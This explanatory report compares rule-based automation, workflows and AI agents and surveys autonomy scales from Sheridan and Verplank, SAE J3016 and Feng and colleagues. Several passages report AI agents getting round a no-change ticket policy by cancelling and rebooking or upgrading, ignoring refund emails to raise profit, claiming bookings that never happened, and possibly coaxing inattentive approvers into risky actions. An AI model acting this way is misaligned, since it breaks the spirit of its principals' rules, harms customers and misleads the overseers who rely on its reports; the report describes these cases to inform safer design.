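# Levels of autonomy in AI agents, and how action, reasoning and memory limit what they can safely do

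## What separates an AI agent from rule-based automation

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions towards a goal, step by step, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search for information and operate other programs on someone's behalf.

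Rule-based automation is older than AI agents. People write every step and branch in advance, as in a payroll run or a standing order at a bank. A workflow is between rule-based automation and an agent, because people still fix the sequence of steps but some steps may call an AI model.

People can, in principle, predict what a rule-based program will do by reading its rules. An agent has no such list of rules, so people who deploy one must decide how far to trust it based on its tools, how well its model reasons, and what it retains from one step to the next. That judgement also determines how much autonomy to allow the agent, meaning the extent to which it acts without involving its user. Engineers and researchers have devised several scales for grading autonomy.

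### One refund request, three designs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop. In one test, a customer has received an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions on sale. If the shop permits only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she would like to know both amounts. The shop's policy permits only one return or exchange per order. The return would save her 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64.

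Suppose the shop handles such requests by written rules. Its website has a button for returns and another for exchanges. When a customer presses the returns button, a program checks that the order exists, the parcel has arrived, no more than 30 days have passed, and the price is at most 100 dollars. If all four conditions hold, the program refunds the customer. Otherwise the request goes to a member of staff. Programmers chose all these steps, perhaps years earlier. According to *ProAgent* (2023), robotic process automation, the office version of this technique, automates repetitive tasks but takes a good deal of human labour to set up.

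The customer with the bottle has no button for "whichever saves more". If she presses "exchange" instead of "return", she loses 12.40 dollars and the program still records a success. However, the program is easy to test because its four yes-or-no conditions have only sixteen combinations. A tester can run them all, try day 30 and day 31, and know how the program will treat every request the form allows.

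In the workflow, the customer writes an email instead. A model reads it and returns one of four labels (return, exchange, question, other), and ordinary code takes over from there. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) calls this pattern routing and gives refund requests as an example. It recommends routing where the categories are distinct and a model can sort requests accurately. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many makers of older automation platforms now offer ready-made blocks in which a model routes customer emails to the right employee or drafts replies to them.

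Here the model chooses among branches whose contents people have written. The email about the bottle is both a return and an exchange. The model may label it "other", in which case an employee reads it, but a worse label sends it where the web form would have. To test this design, the shop needs statistics as well as a list. It can run a few thousand old emails through the model and count the wrong labels. If two in a hundred are wrong, the shop can expect to misroute about that share of similar emails, and it knows they can only go to one of four places.

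In the third design, the agent, the shop gives the model a policy in plain English and a set of tools, and the model decides the order of the steps. The retail agent in τ-bench has fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints its policy, under which the agent must first identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. Before any return, exchange or cancellation, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It must hand the conversation to a human if, and only if, the request is outside what it can do.

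An agent can deal with the bottle properly. It can look up the order, price the cheaper bed and chair, tell the customer both amounts, and register the return once she agrees, even if nobody at the shop anticipated her request. This flexibility also means that a test plan can't list every request and response, because customers can write anything and the same message can lead to different actions on different days.

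The remaining option is to test a sample of the agent's behavior. Yao and colleagues had a second language model play the customer, let the conversation run, and then compared the shop's database with the only correct final state. This method ignores what the agent claims to have done, because those claims can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the final state can also miss errors. An agent that registers the right return without waiting for the customer's "yes" has broken the policy but can still get full marks.

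Because results vary between runs, Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates across tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

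In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task eight times in a row, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸). The failures must therefore have clustered, with the agent handling some requests dependably and others hardly ever. That pattern is more useful for a shop to know than the average. Scores have risen considerably since then. Anthropic reported 88.9% on the retail part of a successor test, τ²-bench, in the system card it published for Claude Opus 4.5.

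It is hard to write an answer key for an agent that handles open conversation. Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for the airline half of τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answers and contradictory policies. An answer key is easier to write for a rule-based system with sixteen combinations of conditions, because a shop's staff can agree on the correct outcome of each.

### Why no definition is agreed

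The three refund designs are a convenient check on the definitions of an agent, because the definitions sort them differently.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 artificial intelligence textbook gives the broadest definition, which covers anything that people can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. All three refund systems would then qualify. Russell and Norvig might not have minded, since they offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems rather than a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

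To separate agents from other programs, Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and it runs once and stops. A thermostat does, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it will measure next. They accepted this result as a risk of any definition and placed the thermostat at the very bottom of the range of agents. The artint.info textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* also counts the thermostat as an agent, one whose designer has built in its preferences. The shop's rule-based program could fall on either side of Franklin and Graesser's definition, and whether it contains an AI model makes no difference. If it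 runs once a night, it resembles the payroll program. If it runs all day and reads order records that it has itself changed, it is more like the thermostat.

Anthropic's guide instead distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that people wrote beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. By this definition, only the third refund design is an agent. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, one of seven compared in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), similarly requires that nobody has specified the system's behaviour in advance. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), is looser. It covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which arguably includes a refund script that runs unattended.

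People have used the word "agent" for fifty years without agreeing on a definition. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind. That seems right, since people who build robots, build email filters or sell language models will notice different things. The properties in question also come in degrees, so any cut-off is a choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, and the two lists share only autonomy by name.

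The disagreement would matter less if people said which definition they were using. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a note on Anthropic's guide of the same name, complained that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone shares their definition. According to Lassiter and Bent, the practical results are that researchers test very different systems under one name, and users misjudge what a system can do and when they need to step in. Anthropic's distinction is the most useful of these for deciding how far to trust a system, because it separates systems whose steps people can list beforehand from those whose steps they can't.

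### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Let *g* be the goal plus any standing instructions, *h*ₜ the session history up to step *t*, and *m*ₜ what the system has retrieved from stored memory at that step.

1. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, joins *g*, *h*ₜ and *m*ₜ into one text. This text has to fit the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time.
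2. The model continues the text, often with some reasoning first, and arrives at an action: *a*ₜ ~ M(*g*, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ). The sign ~ means that the action is a draw from a range of possible actions, each with its own probability.
3. The action normally takes the form of a tool call, a structured request such as "return this item from that order". The scaffold carries it out and receives a result, *o*ₜ.
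4. Action and result join the history: *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).
5. The cycle starts again, unless the model has ended the task or the scaffold has reached a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

In the same notation, the rule-based program is *a* = f(*x*), where *x* is the content of the web form and f is a function that people wrote. In the workflow, a model first turns the email into a label, and then *a* = f(label, order). In both designs f determines the action, whereas the agent has no such function.

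In a successful run for the customer with the water bottle, the model might first call a tool that finds her record, then one that fetches the order and another that fetches the prices of the cheaper bed and chair. Its fourth action is to send her a message with the two amounts, and the result of that action is her reply. The model calls the tool that registers the return only after she replies. No programmer could have written out this run beforehand, because the last action depends on the results of the earlier ones, including her reply.

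A language model keeps nothing between calls. At each step, it works only from the text the scaffold assembled for that step. In τ-bench, the agent can see the database only through the results of its tool calls. If a lookup returns the wrong order, or a line of the instructions is dropped, the model continues from the faulty text.

Mistakes can therefore build on one another, a danger that Anthropic's guide mentions along with higher costs. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, and no step can correct an earlier mistake, a run of 50 steps goes right about 60% of the time. Real agents often do better, since a failed tool call returns an error message and the model can try something else. How much that helps depends on whether anyone can undo the step's effect, and how difficult or expensive that would be. For example, an agent can easily repeat a mistaken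 search but may not be able to recover a mistaken payment.

### Action, reasoning and memory

Before language models, AI researchers spent decades building programs that imitated human cognition with large sets of rules, a memory and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) draws on that tradition to describe agents built on language models by their memory, their action space (everything they can do) and their decision procedure.

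Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's actions into external and internal ones. External actions interact with a person, a website, a robot or another program. Internal actions work on the agent's own memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning uses the contents of working memory to produce new text, such as a plan or a summary. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, selects one and executes it. Many of the agents they surveyed skipped evaluation and selection and executed the first action the model proposed.

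In everyday terms, the scheme consists of action, reasoning and memory. Action here means only external action, the third step of the loop, where the scaffold carries out a tool call and something outside the agent may change. Reasoning is the whole second step, where the model interprets the text and decides what to do. Memory supplies *h*ₜ and *m*ₜ. It includes the current session and persistent memory, which is information stored outside the context window and brought back in later steps or sessions. These parts fail in different ways. An agent may have a tool it should never have had, misjudge its situation despite having all the facts, or reason soundly from a text that lacks an instruction.

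Sumers and colleagues illustrate the design choices with an AI shop assistant that helps customers find products. They would let it read and write records of each customer's purchases and conversations, but give it read-only access to the catalogue and its own code, since it has no reason to change either.

The boundary between an agent and its environment can be unclear, and Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing it by asking who controls the resource in question. A private copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can write to counts as memory, while the live site, which strangers edit, belongs to the environment. They likewise treat running code inside the agent's own closed virtual machine as a form of reasoning, a way to try something out, and running the same code on an outside machine as an external action. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep such trial runs from affecting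 anything outside it and so becoming external actions.

### Autonomy, capability and action space

When people call an agent "powerful", they often conflate three properties. One is capability, which is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. The model that serves the customer with the water bottle can very probably write a database command that deletes all 1,000 orders in the simulated shop, but it has no tool to run that command.

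An agent's tools and access rights make up its action space. If the shop adds a tool that pays any sum to any bank card, the agent's action space becomes much larger, though the model is no cleverer. Sumers and colleagues suggest that developers may do best with the smallest action space that is enough for the task, mainly because more options make decisions harder. They add that some actions, such as deleting files, are riskier than others.

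Autonomy can change while the other two stay fixed. The τ-bench policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a return. This is an approval, a person's consent to a particular action before the agent takes it. If the shop deleted that requirement, the same model with the same tools would act with more autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also understand autonomy as acting without external direction or control, and grade it separately from how much an agent can affect, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can handle.

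Autonomy alone does not separate agents from automation. A thermostat can run for years without anyone's involvement. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* notes that workflows on automation platforms typically start on a schedule or an event and then run unattended. Few people worry about this, because a program with sixteen known cases can do little that its owner has not already seen in a test. Autonomy becomes a serious concern when it is combined with a large action space and a model whose possible choices nobody has listed.

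### What changes when a model replaces the rules

In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a thermostat with four rules, which Sumers and colleagues reproduce. Between 70 and 72 degrees, the thermostat stops. Below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on the electric heater. Below 70, it turns on the furnace if it is off. Above 72, it turns off the furnace if it is on. No rule applies at exactly 70 degrees, but a careful reader can spot that gap and fix it by editing the rules.

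Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as an unusual kind of rule system. Like other rule systems, it maps one text to another, but it draws the output from a probability distribution, and its "rules" are spread over billions of numbers that no one can read. They point out that program code can be inspected but handles only the situations its designer anticipated, while a model can handle new situations but is hard to interpret.

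*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) measured the tradeoff between rule-based automation and an AI agent on a routine job. A physician in Brazil had been collecting mammography and ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's website. The researchers automated the job first with a script whose every click they had programmed, and separately with an agent that read each page and decided what to click. Both used the same criteria for selecting reports and processed the same 69 patients in two rounds, a week apart.

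| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected, of 142 due | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents collected | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy over all decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | 3.0 US cents | 18.7 US cents |

The errors are more instructive than the totals. Schulz and colleagues traced the script's wrong documents to one fault: it sometimes picked the wrong frame of the web page, or one that was still loading. They corrected the code and the fault did not return. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, on the same patients and the same website, and the researchers could not say why. (They also report that both systems completed every patient's downloads, which is hard to square with the five missing reports.)

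The experiment favours the script because the website's layout stayed the same throughout, so it didn't test adaptability, the usual reason for choosing an agent. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model, and a stronger one might well have made fewer errors. For a stable, repetitive task, the result is still consistent with Anthropic's guidance, which advises developers to find the simplest solution that works, use workflows for well-defined tasks, and keep agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

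A stronger model does not remove the uncertainty, and it can add a new kind. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways round this that the test's designers had not foreseen: it cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flight. Each step complied with the letter of the policy. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a case of this kind as a better solution for the customer that the test wrongly marked as a failure. The system card more cautiously describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An airline that sells cheap tickets because they cannot be changed would also see these workarounds as contrary to the spirit of its policy. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic's testers reworded the policy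 to say that it aimed to prevent any route to a change.

The same freedom can work against the customer. Andon Labs runs simulations in which agents manage a vending-machine business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of 8.54 dollars over six runs, compared with 655 dollars for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this test, from the same series, scores agents only on the money left at the end of the simulated year. That goal gives a model an obvious reason to leave the emails unanswered. Real shops face complaints and consumer law, so the figures do not predict what an agent would do in one. They do show that an agent may handle an unforeseen case in an unexpected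 way, and that its goal influences what it does.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four questions from safety engineering: whether a system behaves the same way when run again, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. It concludes that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable, so developers have to measure capability and reliability separately.

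Developers who build agents still keep some rules in fixed code outside the model. In τ-bench, the return tool rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, whatever the model has decided, but other parts of the policy exist only as text that the model may or may not follow. Schulz and colleagues likewise left the downloading and the check for duplicates to fixed code and told the agent not to attempt the extraction itself. A shop can do the same with a refund tool that rejects any sum above 100 dollars, so that the limit holds in every conversation, including those that no tester imagined. But the limit applies to each call separately, and the airline case showed that a series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. The agent could still pay the same customer 100 dollars ten times unless another rule limits the number of refunds.

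## The older scales: ten levels of automation and six levels of driving

A refund limit in fixed code restricts what an agent can do, but the shop still has to decide which of the remaining actions the agent may take without asking anyone. Engineers faced the same choice with underwater machines in the 1970s and cars in the 2010s, and they wrote a scale for each. Later scales for AI agents borrow from both.

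### Ten levels for undersea machines

By the 1970s, divers were reaching depths at which work became too dangerous, and no robot could do varied jobs there alone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a compromise, the teleoperator, a machine with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. In one of their experimental systems, the operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and tried again. Once the operator had stored these steps, they could start the whole job by pressing one button.

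An operator who presses that button hands over part of the work but still decides when it starts and can interrupt it. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation to describe such arrangements. The table paraphrases the version that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reprint in *Human control of AI systems*.

| Level | Division of work |
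|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over for execution |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out once the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and leaves the person time to stop it |
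| 7 | The computer does the job and reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the job and decides what to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone |

At Level 5, the computer "selects an action and implements it if human approves". At Level 6, it "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". A Level 6 machine will therefore go ahead even if the operator has fallen asleep, while a Level 5 machine will wait for approval. From Level 7 to Level 9, the computer does the whole job every time, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about it.

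On this scale, the refund agent in τ-bench works at Level 5 when it registers a return, because it needs the customer's "yes" first. It works at Level 7 or higher when it looks up her order, because it does so without asking anyone.

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report was not meant to provide any. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

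### A separate level for each function

In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a more detailed model. They divided automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gave each its own level, so a system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

The refund agent gathers the order details and calculates the two savings without help, so its first two functions are highly automated. If it presents both amounts and lets the customer choose, the decision is much less automated. The shop can also change one function without changing the others. For example, an employee could decide on expensive returns while the agent still does all the research.

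The three researchers suggested choosing each level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of what is going on, overtrust and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and how serious a mistake would be. Where mistakes would be serious, they would accept a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information but less in making decisions.

### Six levels for cars

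The standard scale for cars is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. J3016 defines each level by the roles of the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Where the level holds |
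|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Everywhere |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Stated conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human driver could manage |

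In J3016, a feature's "operational design domain" is the operating conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways, speeds below a certain limit, or dry weather.

At SAE Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over. At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe state even if nobody responds. The 2021 revision made the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 clearer. As ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, safety depends on the person's response at Level 3 but not at Level 4, although a Level 3 car may have some automatic fallback and a Level 4 car may still alert the people inside.

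SAE International defines people's roles by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. If a driver using a Level 2 feature reads messages, nobody is watching the road, but watching it is still the driver's job.

A level also describes a feature rather than a vehicle, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. Suppose a woman drives to work. She backs out of her garage by hand (SAE Level 0). On a country road she turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps her distance from the car in front while she steers (Level 1). On the motorway she adds lane centring, so the car also steers while she watches (Level 2).

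Then the traffic slows to a crawl, and she switches on a feature designed for motorway jams below 60 km/h. She may read her email as long as she takes over when the car alerts her (Level 3). When the traffic speeds up, the car alerts her, and seconds later she is driving by hand again. At the office she gets out at the entrance to a car park with an automatic parking service, and the empty car finds a space (Level 4). The label "Level 4 car" would be accurate only inside the car park.

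A feature's name doesn't determine its level. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives "traffic jam assist" as an example of Level 2, because the driver has to watch the road throughout.

### The takeover problem

SAE Levels 2 and 3 both rely on a person who has little to do until something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) had already described this problem in industrial plants, where operators were expected to take over in abnormal conditions. Designers who consider the operator unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and the operator gets little practice at them.

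Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which operators who rarely intervene lose skill, miss important signals and become complacent. They then intervene badly when they have to, and their organisation may respond by automating more. The paper cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447 as cases where operators could not identify or fix what had failed. It also reports that after the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly forces, an investigation found that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

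Accidents like these have many causes, so experiments are a better guide to what automation itself contributes. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people run a simulated control task at various levels of automation. While the automation worked normally, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

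Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control. In a simulator at 70 miles per hour, they prompted 26 people to take over from the car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels roughly 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

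Some of the slow drivers probably took their time because nothing was urgent, so the longest times would be shorter in an emergency. But a hurried driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation. The spread matters more than the median because a safe design has to work for slow drivers too. SAE International (2016) requires a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the driver to take over, which would be enough for the typical driver in this experiment but not for the slowest.

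Carmakers have introduced Level 3 cautiously. In December 2021, German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and they later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Waymo went straight to Level 4. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat, though only within set areas. Waymo still employs people who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck.

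### Do single scales mislead?

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, wanted the armed forces to stop using levels of autonomy to plan their systems. Its task force report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called the levels counter-productive because they draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.

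A military mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and the division of work between people and computers can differ for each and change from minute to minute. An unmanned aircraft might take off and follow its route automatically while people on the ground interpret its video, so no single level describes it. Unmanned aircraft can also involve many people, and the Defense Science Board found that it was not uncommon for 170 to support one combat air patrol. Instead of assigning a single level, the board recommended that designers set out which tasks fall to people and which to computers, for each phase of a mission and each rank of decision-maker.

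Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), add that "autonomy" has two meanings. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, which is close to capability. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which is how this report defines autonomy. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The dangerous mismatch is the opposite one, where a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify. Rating autonomy with a single number hides both kinds of mismatch. Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous.

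People who write rules for AI still have a reason to keep levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators risk applying the same standards to very different agents, needlessly burdening harmless ones and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. A regulator can write "SAE Level 3" to tell manufacturers that the person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over.

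The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Defense Science Board objected mainly to treating levels as a development plan in which each step improves on the last. It acknowledged that Sheridan meant them as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Used as a vocabulary, J3016 also avoids part of the objection, because each level comes with named duties and operating conditions. But the mismatch between ability and freedom remains, because a manufacturer can design a feature for Level 4 and still build it badly.

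Liu and colleagues' method for rating the risk of AI agents records an autonomy level but doesn't rely on it alone. It also scores the agent on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, how many systems the agent can reach, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so an agent that asks before every step can still rate as high-risk if those steps are irreversible.

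### From cars to software agents

Much of this also applies to software agents. A shop can set a level for each kind of action, just as each of a car's features has its own level, so that its agent can look up orders freely but must ask before giving a refund. For each action, the shop can also ask J3016's questions about who would notice a mistake, who would deal with it, and how much time they would have.

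Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if a human approves, is more practical for many software tasks than for driving. An agent that needs approval for a refund can usually wait until morning, but a car at 70 miles per hour can't wait for a distracted driver. Level 6, where the computer tells the human what it will do in time for them to stop it, is harder because an agent may take dozens of actions while its user reads about the first one.

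Stopping is also a less dependable fallback for an agent than for a car. A Level 4 car that can't continue can often pull over, and a parked car is fairly safe. An agent that stops halfway through a task may leave problems behind. In the airline test, one workaround was to cancel a booking and make a new one. If the agent stopped between those two steps, the passenger would have no seat.

The largest difference between cars and agents is that an agent's operating conditions are much harder to specify. An engineer can describe the conditions for a traffic-jam feature in a few lines, and the car can check many of them with a map, a speedometer and a rain sensor. Even this list is never complete, because roads contain surprises. An agent limited to customer emails about returns can still receive one containing instructions written to mislead it. A coding agent may encounter any file, error message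 or web page, and no sensor can detect when it has left the conditions its developers tested.

Tsamados and colleagues argue that designers can specify operating conditions only as far as they can foresee them, and complex surroundings contain many unknowns and keep changing. Models built on very large datasets, including language models, make this harder because people control them mainly through free text, which allows an enormous range of inputs, and because their providers update them regularly. A shop that tested its agent in March may, without knowing it, be using a different model in June.

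Developers can restrict the agent's environment instead. Tsamados and colleagues note that unforeseen situations become less likely when a system or its environment is simpler. The shop could let its agent read only the current customer's orders, block the open web and pass every request that isn't a return to an employee. Those limits are easier to enforce than a list of everything customers might write, but each one removes some of the flexibility the shop chose an agent for.

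## Five levels defined by the user's role

SAE International's driving levels set out what the person in the car has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents in a similar way. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and names each of the five levels after the role left to that user.

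| Feng level | User's role | Who plans | When the agent stops for the user | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Before any action the user has not requested | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent | When it gets stuck or the user steps in | Editing the agent's work, taking over, handing back |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | When it wants preferences, expertise or missing information | Commenting, pausing, requesting changes |
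| 4 | Approver | Agent | At an obstacle it can't resolve or a consequential action | Approving or refusing, and choosing beforehand what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Never | Reading the log, emergency off switch |

A user who can take over the work directly at Feng Level 2 may no longer be able to at Level 3. At Level 5, the user can influence the work only by switching the agent off.

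### One agent at all five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with one agent. Its model can operate a computer through the screen, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on an ordinary computer it shares with the user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Feng Level 1, the user plans the work, even if the agent could. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report at the click of a button, and proposes the next lines of code when the user opens a code editor. It judges which data sources are more reliable only if the user asks. Feng and colleagues think this arrangement suits high-stakes expert work and people learning a skill. Microsoft Copilot is one of their examples.

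As a collaborator, the user edits a plan drafted by the agent. In the example, the user hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the user and agent work in parallel. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. If the agent starts repeating the same searches or citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its work.

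The Feng Level 3 agent draws up a longer plan that includes a broad review of the literature, closer reading of a few works, research questions, and data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before any data work, so the agent removes the last step from the plan. As it works, it asks the user which areas to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can comment on the draft, pause the agent and have it repeat a step, but can't freely edit what it produces.

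At Feng Level 4, the user can read the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments. The user specifies beforehand which situations need approval, such as any login screen. The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and interrupts only for problems such as an analysis tool that requires an access key. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no, whereas a Feng Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

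At Feng Level 5, the user is an observer who makes a request and gets back a finished report with code and charts. The agent revises its plan and works around every obstacle without telling anyone. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of these agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound when nobody intervenes. They think Feng Level 5 may be justified where the material is so complex that a person would introduce mistakes, or where the agent works in a sandbox.

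Feng and colleagues also acknowledge the weak point of Feng Level 4, which is that people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. They add that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective runs against its user's, could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

The levels also depend on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In the shop from τ-bench, the user is the customer. When the refund agent waits for her "yes" before registering a return, it works at Feng Level 4, even though nobody at the shop, which pays the refund, has approved anything. In a chain of agents, the approver could be an AI, with no person involved. A low Feng level therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone responsible is supervising the agent.

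### Choice or consequence of capability?

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They support it with an example in which the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels and only the user's role changes. A highly capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a much weaker one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task.

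They also treat autonomy as separate from the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent with only a calculator works through a large volume of sums in the background without supervision, so it is highly autonomous even though it can do very little.

They contrast their scale with earlier ones that, in their reading, connect powerful capabilities mainly with the higher levels. One of these comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper mostly about how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as people can. The paper rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Performance starts at "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" systems match at least the median skilled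 adult, "Expert" ones the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" ones the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar models as "Emerging AGI".

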